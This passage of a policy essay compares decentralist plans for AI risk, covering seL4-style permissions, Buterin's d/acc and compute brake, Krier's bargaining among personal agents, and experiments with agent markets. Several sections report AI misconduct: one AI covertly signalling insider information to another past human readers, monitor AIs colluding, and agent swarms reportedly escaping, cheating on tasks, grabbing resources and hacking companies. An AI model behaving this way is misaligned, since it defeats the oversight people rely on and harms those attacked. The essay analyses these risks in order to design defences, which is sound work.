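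The weak point is who gets to consent. The same chapter blames the atrocities people commit against animals on animals having no institution through which to refuse. Civilization therefore seems to be aligned with those who can refuse it. It has treated people increasingly well during centuries when it depended on their work, which is little evidence of how it would treat them once AIs did the work better.

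The chapter replies with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better than you at everything, it can gain by specializing in what it does best and buying the rest from you. The theory is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that you will earn enough to eat. An AI might also gain more from your land than from trading with you, so you need assurance that it can't take the land.

### Permissions, rivals and overlapping checks

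The design centres on a small set of fixed rules modelled on seL4. seL4 is a kernel, the core program of an operating system, which manages the hardware and controls what other programs can access. On seL4, a program can use a file or device only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token the program can't forge. If a photo viewer holds capabilities only for one folder and the screen, an attacker who takes over the viewer can use those but can't read the owner's bank records or send anything over the network.

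Computer scientists call this the principle of least privilege. It appeals to people who worry about superintelligence because it doesn't require the defender to be cleverer than the attacker. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4's code meets its specification. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it can't prevent a program from persuading its user to grant it more permissions.

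The United States Constitution applies a similar principle to people by giving officials limited powers and setting institutions against one another, which makes government slower but tyranny harder. The Foresight Institute chapter describes James Madison as someone who saw large institutions as superintelligences and was terrified of their values. He therefore built a system to avoid the worst outcomes even if the people in charge were not angels. The system has held up well for more than two centuries, though not perfectly. Duettmann notes that in 2020 the country had 35 national emergencies in force, each of which the president renewed every year, and that power has moved from the states to the federal government.

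These two models differ in who enforces the rules. The photo viewer can't overpower the seL4 kernel, because the kernel controls the machine. In Bostrom's terms, seL4 is a singleton on its own computer, though one that only enforces background rules. A constitution is enforced by its own participants, and it survives only while enough of them find it in their interest to defend it. A world of competing AIs would depend on its participants in the same way, so it wouldn't automatically be as secure as seL4.

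The last part of the design concerns anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. A company that gives its bookkeeping to an AI, for example, can pick a system with a good record, inspect how it works, limit it to small payments, explain what it wants, reward good work and monitor the results. Each of these safeguards can fail, so the book recommends combining them. Three checks that each miss one fraud in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their failures are independent, but still one in ten if they all miss the same frauds.

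AIs that monitor other AIs could easily share their blind spots, or even cooperate with them. The Foresight Institute chapter describes an experiment in which an AI had unfavorable inside information about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When asked about the shares, it mentioned clouds appearing on the horizon. The remark meant nothing to human readers, but a second AI decoded it and changed its investment advice.

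Incidents since then have made this worry more pressing. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, swarms of AI agents at OpenAI got loose in mid-2026, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents came from one developer, and agents from rival developers might collude less, but having many AIs doesn't guarantee that they will check one another.

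According to the chapter, AIs whose code is open could prove to each other how they will behave, and so keep agreements that people would break. For example, Alice's agent might release her half of a project only if Bob's half arrives by Friday, and Bob could confirm this by reading the agent's code. The chapter also says the same ability could let AIs cooperate so well with each other that they leave humans out.

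### Why rivals might attack first

The most original argument in *Gaming the Future* is about the period before any AI takes over. If one of the several countries with nuclear weapons comes to believe that somebody else's AI will soon be able to conquer the world, it has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the belief is wrong.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance that the bid for dominance succeeds, *L* what the rival loses if it does, *C* the cost of attacking, and *q* the chance that an attack stops the bid. A rival who waits expects to lose *pL*. One who attacks pays *C* and still loses *pL* if the attack fails, for an expected loss of *C* + (1 − *q*)*pL*. Attacking is therefore better when

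*qpL* > *C*.

Suppose *C* is 30, *L* is 100 and an attack has an even chance of working. The rival should attack if it thinks the bid is more than 60% likely to succeed. If it regards permanent subjection as three times as bad, so that *L* is 300, the threshold falls to 20%.

The developer's good intentions barely affect this calculation. Even an AI that would faithfully carry out Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition could provoke a war, because foreign generals could not check what it was going to do. Critics can therefore oppose the attempt to build a dominant AI without relying on Hayek.

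The argument has limits. America had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and nobody attacked it to prevent one, mainly because nobody could have succeeded. Fear of attack may also lead a developer to hide its progress and hurry, which would be worse than an open bid for dominance. Several AI projects at similar levels could frighten one another just as much if each believed that a small lead would be decisive. Splitting AI among many owners therefore doesn't remove the danger. A takeover has to look impossible, which requires defences that people trust.

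The book does recommend such defences, including secure computers and physical defences in which many parties watch each other. They are meant to separate competition in intelligence from the means of using that intelligence violently. If intelligence alone couldn't break into anything, a rival's more intelligent AI would be an economic problem rather than a military one.

### What Buterin wants to speed up

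Buterin reached a similar conclusion while responding to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted more technology and faster markets. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He called his approach d/acc, where the "d" stands for several things, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He wanted to favour technology that makes protecting people easier than attacking them and that doesn't put a central authority in charge of the protection.

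Buterin's models are places where geography favored defense. Mountains helped Switzerland keep a government so decentralized that many Swiss don't know who their president is, and they helped the hill peoples of Southeast Asia avoid control by the states around them. Nothing comparable survived on the open Eurasian steppe, where attack was easy. These examples are suggestive, but some mountainous countries have very bad governments.

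| Threat | Technologies Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|
| War | Infrastructure that keeps working without long supply chains, such as satellite internet |
| Pandemics | Clean indoor air, cheap tests, early detection and open-source vaccines |
| Hacking | Secure chips and operating systems, blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs |
| Deception | Fact-checking that both political camps accept, prediction markets and scam warnings |

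A zero-knowledge proof lets you prove one fact without revealing others. For example, you could show a website that you are a citizen of a particular country without revealing which citizen you are. The website can then keep out fake accounts without anyone keeping a central register of who said what.

Much of this technology would be hard to sell because it also protects people who don't pay for it. If a school filters its air, for example, the pupils' grandparents are safer too. Buterin therefore wants ways to fund such public goods without a central planner, who might abuse the power or make plans that soon go out of date. *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025) describes one called deep funding. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third and by how much. Competing AI models then answer thousands of similar questions, and the answers from the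 models that best match the jurors determine where the money goes.

Small questions are easier to answer well. In a study Buterin cites, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 of them or 200,000. Deep funding also uses AI cleverly to spread human judgment without replacing it. But somebody still has to choose the jurors, and they can compare only existing projects.

### Why one group in charge frightens him

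Buterin quotes the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Even a despot had limited attention and had to rely on local officials, so there were always places where people could hide, regroup and eventually improve things. Buterin fears that AI will remove these limits. He reasons that if 500 employees can serve over a hundred million customers, a board of five people might control a whole country. Robot soldiers would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

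In November 2023 he polled his followers on what to do about AI that was too dangerous for everyone to have. In all nine polls, a majority preferred delaying it by ten years to letting a single company, government or international body monopolize it. The samples were small and his followers are hardly typical, but the results were consistent. People may reject a benevolent monopoly because they don't trust anyone to run it, before they have considered whether it would know enough.

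Buterin (2026) repeats the warning in *Contra Scott on SURA*, which criticizes Scott Alexander's "Plan C". Alexander's first choice is still a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but Alexander also wants to keep Plan C open. Under Plan C, AI companies that care about alignment get as far ahead as possible. Just before AI becomes really dangerous, they pause together, concentrate on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

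Buterin thinks this amounts to an openly nationalist race, however much kinder its proponents are. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that if everybody who felt sure of being right acted this way, each laboratory would see the others as dangerous, and an arms race would follow. This is a milder version of the first-strike argument. It is a good objection to Plan C as a general rule, but Alexander could reply that the race is already happening and that careful companies can't end it by dropping out.

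Buterin also worries that having many AIs, which he calls "polytheistic AI", is "an inherently unstable equilibrium", because the strongest AI might improve itself and leave the others behind. Even if superintelligent AIs stayed in balance, humans could end up as their pets. In the long term, he hopes people will merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually by uploading their minds. But merging would not by itself stop one enhanced person from overpowering the others.

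### Liability and an emergency brake

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that better vaccines and operating systems could take decades, whereas superintelligent AI might be only a few years away. He therefore considered what regulation he would support if the danger were that close.

He starts with liability, so that people harmed by AI can sue. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does, and this would encourage companies to build tools that stay under a person's control. Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that run AI services and the developers who build the models. His most unusual suggestion is to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable. If an AI broke into a laboratory's machines and used them to make a virus, the laboratory would have to pay, which would give it a strong reason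 to secure its machines.

Hayek would probably have liked the principle of liability because, like Max's tax on smoke, it leaves each laboratory to find its own best precaution. But liability works badly for the largest disasters, since no one could collect damages after human extinction. It also hardly constrains armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of such a disaster.

If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Manufacturers would put a security chip in new industrial AI hardware, and the hardware would stop unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could shut down everyone else's hardware and quietly exempt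 their own army's. Ordinary laptops would not need the chip.

A switch that could turn off most of the world's AI is an odd proposal from a leading decentralist, but it is centralized only in a narrow sense. The signatories couldn't tell anyone what to compute or which companies to favour, so they would need very little of the knowledge that a planner needs. They would only have to recognize an emergency, though that is difficult.

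Requiring all three signatures would let any one signatory stop every data centre fitted with the chip, either out of caution or to extract concessions. Buterin doesn't discuss this problem. If two signatures were enough, no signatory could do this alone, but two allies could keep the machines running even when the third had good reason to stop them. The scheme would also take years to work, because older hardware would not have the chip.

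Buterin calls both measures temporary, since in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do today. He has also become less hopeful about slowing AI down, and Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that he now considers it futile. His latest proposals, as EconoTimes summarizes them, include open models, distributed defences and cryptographic checks. They also include cross-border oversight, so he hasn't given up on coordination altogether.

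### What it took to decentralize Ethereum

Buterin has spent years trying to keep Ethereum decentralized, so he has better evidence than most people about whether decentralization lasts without deliberate effort. The computers that run Ethereum use several competing programs, called clients, to agree on the state of the ledger. If one client is too popular, a single bug in it can cripple the network. When clients with more than a third of the network's voting power fail together, the rest can't make new transactions final.

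One of these clients, Prysm, once had more than 70% of the network. Buterin reports that its share fell to under 45%, and says the market didn't do this by itself. People noticed the danger, published the figures and pressed one another to switch. He describes this as an attempt to carry out an old libertarian dream by using social pressure in place of an antitrust regulator.

Ethereum only partly achieved this goal. Week in Ethereum News' *Eth News and Links* put Prysm's share at 41% around the end of 2023, still above the danger threshold. Ethereum also uses a second kind of client to carry out transactions, and Geth had about 84% of that share. A single service, Lido, controlled nearly 32% of the currency people deposited to help run the network.

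The effort later proved worthwhile when a bug hit Prysm. About 23% of the network went offline, according to U.Today's *Ethereum Offline?*, while the other clients kept running. At Prysm's old share, the same bug could have taken far more than a third of the network offline. But another client, Lighthouse, may be taking the lead. A reader commenting on *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* put its share at 69% in data from one relay service, and noted that operators hardly switched clients after the failure. The data cover only part of the network and include operators who run more than one client, so Lighthouse's true share could be quite different.

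AI would be much harder to keep diverse than Ethereum's clients. The clients are free and do the same job, and their developers gain little from having a majority. The owner of the best AI can earn billions from it and use it to build a better one. If Ethereum needed a public campaign to bring one client's share below half, a world of competing AIs would probably need something stronger, such as antitrust law. Somebody would have to enforce that law, and Séb Krier's proposal for bargaining among personal AI agents gives the job to the state.

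### What stops the strongest participant

*Gaming the Future* acknowledges that its design depends on each participant being small compared with everyone else. If one grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger, it no longer has a reason to respect the rules. Duettmann hopes that others would notice early and form a coalition to restore the balance.

Duettmann's example is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and made Sweden and France guarantors of the Holy Roman Empire's constitution. (Duettmann names Spain instead of Sweden.) In the 1680s Louis XIV of France seized territory, including Strasbourg, from the Empire he was supposed to protect. Coalitions do form against the strongest power, but they can be slow, destructive and only partly successful. The coalition against Louis needed nine years of war to make him return much of what he had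 taken, and he kept Strasbourg.

Whether they succeed depends partly on how many resources an attack takes. Suppose an attacker needs *k* times the defender's resources to break through, so that a *k* of 3 favours defence and a *k* of one third favours attack by the same factor. Suppose also that there are ten equal participants and an eleventh, which may be stronger, that wants to overpower the rest. The table below shows what share of everyone's combined resources the eleventh would need.

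| Cost of attack relative to defence (*k*) | Share needed if the ten unite | Share needed to defeat one of the ten alone |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 25% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 3 | 75% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |

The figures come from comparing the attacker's resources with *k* times the defender's. Eleven equal participants would each have about 9% of the total. When attack takes far fewer resources than defence, even a participant well below that share could destroy any one of the others, so nobody is safe and everyone has a reason to strike first. When defence takes only a tenth of the resources that attack does, a participant can control nearly half of the total and still be unable to conquer a single neighbour.

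Easy defence and coordination can therefore partly replace each other. The weak hardly need allies when *k* is 10, but they need them badly when it is 1, and the strongest then has a strong reason to bribe or frighten them into staying apart. Easy defence would also help address the fear that competition will wear away human values, because people who refused to compete could survive behind their defences.

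The table is only accurate if everyone's share stays the same, which might not happen with AI. Buterin explained why in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a leader who is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead, but the gap widens if an AI's growth rate rises as it becomes more capable. A single breakthrough could also widen the gap suddenly.

In a hypothetical example, a follower starts with a capability of 1 and initially grows 10% a year, while a leader starts with 1.1 and initially grows 11%. Each one's growth rate then rises in proportion to its capability.

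| Year | Follower | Leader | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 times |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 times |

For eight years nothing alarming happens. If defence takes a third of the resources that attack does, the leader becomes strong enough to break through after about 8.6 years. If defence takes only a tenth, the breakthrough comes about four months later. No real system could follow such a curve for long, since the leader's capability would become infinite soon after year 9, and information leaking to the follower would slow the divergence. But the example shows that defence needing fewer resources than attack protects well against a lead that stays modest and poorly against one that keeps accelerating. Security like seL4's, which doesn't weaken as the attacker gets smarter, would hold up better, but only against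 attacks that come through the computer.

Deterrence offers some protection even where defence is expensive. No country can stop a large nuclear attack, yet nuclear powers have mostly avoided fighting one another because the victim could retaliate. Deterrence works only while the victim's weapons would survive a first strike. An AI that could find every submarine or disable every missile would remove this protection, and its rivals would have a strong reason to act before it was ready.

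### Recent evidence from computers and biology

Computer security best shows how AI shifts the balance between attack and defence, because AI already does a lot of both. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had discovered that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation state. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to get flaws repaired before attackers could exploit them.

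Hurried repairs can also cause problems. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz describes a wave of computer failures that month, which officials and companies blamed on overloaded systems or rushed patches, denying any attack.

In the long run, the advantage could shift to defenders. Once somebody fixes a flaw, everyone can install the fix, and attackers can no longer use that flaw against anyone who has installed it. Software that engineers have proved correct also has fewer flaws. AI can help write both the fixes and the proofs. For now, though, an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, so defenders have to fix them all.

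Cryptography used to be the clearest case of defence being much easier than attack. Encrypting a message takes a fraction of a second, while breaking the encryption could take longer than the age of the universe. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that by early December 2026, after advances in code-breaking, American security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging everyone to move quickly to new methods. Those methods may well hold, but Buterin's signatures, zero-knowledge proofs and blockchains all depend on cryptography, and a single mathematical discovery can make a cryptographic defence useless.

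Mowshowitz adds that such discoveries could be much more frightening if American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead. Project Glasswing partly supports this, because defenders could start early only because Anthropic kept Mythos to itself at first. Buterin wants open models partly so that defenders everywhere can use them. Both have a point, and a compromise would be to give defenders a head start and release the model later. But a head start of a few months does little good if most repairs take longer.

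In biology the attacker may have the bigger advantage. Buterin wrote in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and have the result within five days, and that people might never find out who released an artificial virus. A vaccine takes longer to make, and people then have to take it. But some defences, such as cleaning the air, work against new viruses as well as old ones because they don't require anyone to know what the virus is.

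Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because buildings already filter their air and about 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a tester detects the virus. This is plausible for a moderately contagious disease. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filtering cuts that to 1.5. If 60% of people then reduce the infections they cause by 60%, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. But the same measures would leave the average at 4.8 for a virus as contagious as measles, with each person normally infecting 15 others, and someone designing a weapon would have good reason to make it that contagious.

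Making such viruses harder to obtain is therefore also worthwhile. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz notes that by late November 2026 the United States had a national policy on screening nucleic acids, which means checking orders for custom-made DNA and RNA for dangerous sequences. Screening is cheap and could stop an attack before anyone had to filter the air. But it needs coordination of a kind decentralists usually distrust, because a customer refused by one company can try another company or another country.

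## Séb Krier's proposal for bargaining among personal AI agents

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, wants people to settle most of their conflicts by bargaining, with an AI agent negotiating for each of them. He leaves some decisions to the state, such as refusing a customer who orders dangerous DNA.

### The central planner's fallacy

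Krier calls the picture of AGI as one omniscient mind "the central planner's fallacy all over again". Like Hayek, he thinks a central authority can't know enough about people's circumstances. He also argues that running the most general model for every small task is very expensive, so companies will compress general models into cheaper specialists. He therefore expects a huge variety of agents, services and robots, and thinks that talking about "AGI" as a single thing is like talking about "Finance" that way.

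The argument about cost shows there will probably be many models. But one owner could still control them all, as with the software specialists in *Gaming the Future*. Krier also expects many agents to descend from a few common ancestors. His criticism is fair against people who expect one model to do everything, but weaker against those who fear a single owner.

The most important agent to Krier is a personal advocate. It learns your preferences through long conversations and negotiates for you with millions of other agents. It might know that you put up with loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, or that you would share a car to work if it added less than ten minutes to the trip.

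### What Coase argued

When a factory or a vehicle harms people who have no say, economists call the harm an externality, and governments usually respond with a rule or a tax. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved could settle the matter themselves if bargaining were cheap and easy.

Suppose the owner of a diesel truck wants to send it down a street of 40 households to avoid a detour that would cost $6. The households have the right to keep it out. If they ask for $4 in total, the owner pays them and the truck drives through, but if they ask for $9, perhaps because a child on the street has asthma, it takes the detour.

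Now suppose the truck's owner has the right to use the street. If the fumes do $4 of harm, the households won't pay the $6 it would take to send the truck another way, so it drives through. If the fumes do $9 of harm, the households can pay the owner $7 to go round. Who holds the right affects who ends up richer, but not which route the truck takes.

This result assumes there are no transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding the people affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal. On a real street, these costs would come to far more than $6, so the council bans trucks or does nothing. Krier thinks AI agents could cut them almost to zero. The truck's agent would compare each street's "clean air fee" with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour were in labour and needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents could drop the fee immediately.

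Krier accepts that somebody must first decide whether people have a right to quiet or a right to make noise. He would start with the rights courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them. He also concedes that the starting point can affect the outcome. A poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs cash, and people often demand more to give something up than they would have paid for it. His remedies include public vouchers for agents, and deciding questions such as a neighbourhood's character by equal votes instead of payments.

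One reader on the Cosmos Institute site, which published the essay, objected that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it. Their attitude may change if agents handle the payments out of sight, though some dislike the idea of selling clean air at any price.

### When one household overstates its price

The example so far assumes that the agents report their households' wishes honestly. Suppose the truck does 10 cents' worth of harm to each of the 40 households, $4 in total, and each household receives whatever it asks for. If one household asks for $2.50 instead of 10 cents, the total requested rises to $6.40, the truck takes the detour, and the street and the truck's owner together lose a deal worth $2.

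That household asked for 40 cents too much. Had it asked for $2, the total would have been $5.90, the truck would have come through, and the household would have made a profit of $1.90. If it doesn't know what a detour costs but thinks any amount from $4 to $8 is equally likely, its best request is $2.10. Half the deals would then fail, but the household would make an average profit of $1 per truck, whereas an honest request would earn it no profit. A more capable agent would estimate the cost of the detour better and exaggerate more precisely.

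Krier anticipates this problem and suggests that neighbours form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software uses these figures to produce a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same clearing price, so he argues that members can't raise their payment by overstating their minimum and may lose the deal if they try.

He doesn't specify how the software sets the clearing price, and his claim depends on it. If the price is the total of the members' numbers divided by 40, adding a dollar to your number raises your own payment by 2.5 cents, so members still gain a little by overstating their harm. If the price comes from outside the club, members do best by reporting honestly, but good deals can fail. Suppose the club is offered the truck's full $6, or 15 cents per household. Thirty-nine households suffer 9 cents of harm each,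 and the family with the asthmatic child suffers 49 cents. The total harm is only $4, but the family refuses 15 cents, so the truck has to go around.

A third rule fixes both problems by paying each household the most it could have asked for without stopping the deal. The amount a household asks for then doesn't affect its payment, so it has no reason to lie, and the truck drives through whenever it should. But the payments total $84, and the truck's owner saves only $6.

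### Two impossibility results

Cleverer design would not remove these difficulties. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied one seller, one buyer and one object. Each trader privately knows what the object is worth to them, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap. They proved that if both traders act in their own interest, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale exactly when the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider adds money or some traders have to take part at an expected loss.

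Suppose the buyer and seller could each value the object at anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. In one procedure, both name a price at the same moment and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If the seller values the object at $40 and the buyer values it at $60, a shrewd seller names about $52 and a shrewd buyer about $48, so they miss a deal worth $20. Shrewd traders make a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better on average. Making every worthwhile sale happen would take an outside payment of about $17 per negotiation, as much as the average gain from trading.

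The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile trade. The loss can also be modest. In the $0 to $100 example, the best procedure misses 44% of worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the smallest gains, so it captures about 84% of the possible total. That is a large improvement if the traders would otherwise never have met.

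Large groups do much worse. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) considered a yes-or-no decision that everyone must accept, where each person's gain or loss is private and independent of other people's. They proved under mild conditions that the chance of agreeing on a "yes" that would benefit the group as a whole approaches zero as the group grows. This can happen even when everyone knows that "yes" would be better for the group.

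Suppose half the households in a town don't mind delivery trucks and half suffer 20 cents of harm each, but only the households know which they are. A delivery company would gain 15 cents per household from using the streets. Average harm is 10 cents, so in a large town the deal is almost certainly worth making. But households that mind will refuse anything below 20 cents, and the others can pretend to mind. In a group of two, a false claim might prevent the deal, which discourages lying. In a group of 40,000, one claim has almost no effect on whether the deal happens, so households have little reason to be honest. The company would have to pay nearly everyone 20 cents, which is more than the 15 cents per household it would gain.

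Krier's warning that overstating "just risks killing the deal" therefore applies less as the group grows. He imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition against a factory in a nanosecond. The agents could exchange messages that fast, but they would still have to find out what each resident would accept.

Easier communication doesn't solve this problem, because agents can send false messages as easily as true ones. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including one in which agents exchange a million offers a second. Any outcome that self-interested traders reach through complicated bargaining could also be reached by asking them how much they value the good, under rules that make honesty optimal, so the proof only has to show that no such rules work.

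Krier suggests using zero-knowledge proofs to protect people's privacy. Such a proof could confirm that a doctor has diagnosed a child with asthma, but not the lowest payment the parents would accept, because nobody has certified that amount. His agents also have conflicting duties, since bargaining hard for a user means hiding the user's true minimum, which the system needs.

Messages that take less effort to write can even carry less information. A reader on the Cosmos Institute site gave the example of job applications. Writing a good one used to take effort, which showed that the applicant cared, but AI now produces them by the hundred.

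The result for large groups assumes that people's harms are independent, but neighbours who breathe the same fumes probably suffer similar harm. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, showed that when harms are correlated, a mediator can use everyone else's reports to judge each person's, and large groups can reach the efficient decision after all. But his payment rules are rather odd. In the simplest version, people who claim to suffer are paid only if everyone makes the same claim, and the government has to absorb large swings in its budget. AI might achieve something similar by checking claims against medical records and distance from the road, but this requires some of the surveillance that Drago and Laine fear.

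Krier's other remedy is a fee on high demands. Anyone who tries to block a building by claiming their property is worth $10 million would have to pay tax on that amount. This discourages exaggeration, but it also charges the most to people with the strongest sincere objections, such as the family with the asthmatic child, who would have to pay for their right to refuse.

A fee of this kind gives up some of the voluntariness that made bargaining attractive, but that can be a sensible trade. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), which applies the theorem to negotiations over insulating buildings, concludes that the question is which property to relax and what would be lost by relaxing it. A city can accept some missed deals, pay a subsidy, or compel people to take part.

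These theorems don't prove that planning is better. A planner could escape the same limits only by compelling people, and would still have to learn how much harm the truck does. The case for bargaining is strongest when a few parties have a lot to gain from a deal, and weakest for pollution that affects a whole city, which is where governments most often step in.

Some deals fail even when no one has private information. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that replace workers with AI, which reduces the spending all companies depend on. They would do better if they all held back, but each gains by automating regardless of what the others do. They therefore would not keep an agreement to hold back, even if negotiation were free. Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down when many people are involved.

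### Experiments with markets of AI agents

According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), some economists have speculated that AI agents could bring about a "Coasean Singularity", in which transaction costs almost vanish. Researchers have begun to test how such agents behave.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer wants certain dishes and features such as parking. The customer's agent searches for restaurants, questions their agents, receives offers and pays. An order is worth nothing to the customer if it lacks anything they asked for.

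When the search gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the ideal result. But as the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave quick replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones. This matters for Krier's proposal because prices guide people well only if somebody compares them. All these models are more than a year old, so newer agents may wait for more offers.

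Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten newer models to see whether agents trade better when they know more about each other. In one test, three buyers and three sellers each named a price once. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, and a pair traded if the bid covered the asking price. Agents given "rankings" knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs, while agents given "exact values" knew every value and cost.

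| Model | Share of possible gains with rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The losses came from the prices agents named, not from ignorance. With Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the rules still paired buyers and sellers who could have realized over 99% of the possible gains. But sellers who could see how much buyers would pay asked for more, buyers offered less, and many pairs failed to agree. Removing private information doesn't guarantee good deals either, at least when agents get only one chance to name a price.

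More detail did improve the results of complicated trades. When two agents swapped ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models and left the other almost unchanged. Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that knew everything and proposed the deal with the largest total gain, which either side could refuse. The results came close to the maximum possible gain. This is only limited evidence for central planning, because the researchers supplied the true values, and a planner would find it hard to get honest reports of them.

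The most direct test of whether good rules produce honesty is in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), which used an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay, so you can't do better than bid your true value. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other did so in only 3.3% of them, although its bids were close and the right bidder always won. The error was harmless in this simple auction, but it shows that an agent won't necessarily be honest just because honesty is in its interest.

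Markets of agents may also be less decentralized than they look. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used AI agents to repeat an experiment first run with human buyers and expert sellers. The agents generally took part more often than people had, but their trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers.

### Law, providers and users

Krier wants each agent to answer to three layers of authority, which he compares to nested Russian dolls:

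1. The law is the outermost layer. No agent may help its user commit fraud, attack a hospital's computers or obtain materials for a biological weapon.
2. Inside the law, companies compete to provide agents and set their own terms. A company may refuse to let its agent discuss some topics, and users who dislike this can go elsewhere.
3. Within those terms, the individual user decides what the agent should value and how it should behave.

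This answers the critics' complaint about a fixed alignment target, because there are millions of targets and each can change with its user. Krier doesn't think alignment is something to be "solved" once. He expects it to come mostly from competition, since nobody wants an agent that cheats them, and users who can switch easily will soon abandon a bad one.

The second half of that claim holds only if people notice when their agent is bad. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that they may not. For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who had no say once trading began. The agents made 186 real deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12.

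People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 who had the stronger model in one mixed run and the weaker in the other, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker's, which is not far from chance. The participants were friendly colleagues trading items such as ping-pong balls and a broken bicycle. Independent reviewers could compare agents for people who can't, but someone has to publish those comparisons, because users' own satisfaction won't reveal the difference between agents.

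Krier's layers resemble an approach he borrows from Joel Leibo and colleagues, who compare progress in a 2025 paper to sewing an "ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt". Unlike coherent extrapolated volition, their approach doesn't depend on eventual agreement, so each community's AI systems follow local norms, adapt over time and answer to several centres of oversight. This fits the world as it is, but it leaves open what happens when communities with different norms deal with each other, for example when one town's agents treat a price as binding and the next town's treat it as an opening bid. Somebody still has to supply framework rules for those dealings.

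Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, develop the idea into a polycentric system, with many independent centres of decision-making. Developers would supply adaptable models, and a market of other organizations would sell sets of values to add to them. For example, a parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Governments would set broad goals and license competing private regulators to check that AI systems meet them.

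The paper divides alignment into preventing harm and helping people flourish. It argues that preventing harm can arguably work under some central direction, but helping people flourish can't, because knowledge of what makes a life good is scattered among the people living it. This is Hayek's argument applied to the good life, and it seems right that no single office could design a good life for everyone. But the argument concedes a lot to people who worry about dominant AI, since most of them worry mainly about harm. The proposal also gives most of the choice to buyers, and a child has to live with the package a parent picked.

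### General intelligence from groups of agents

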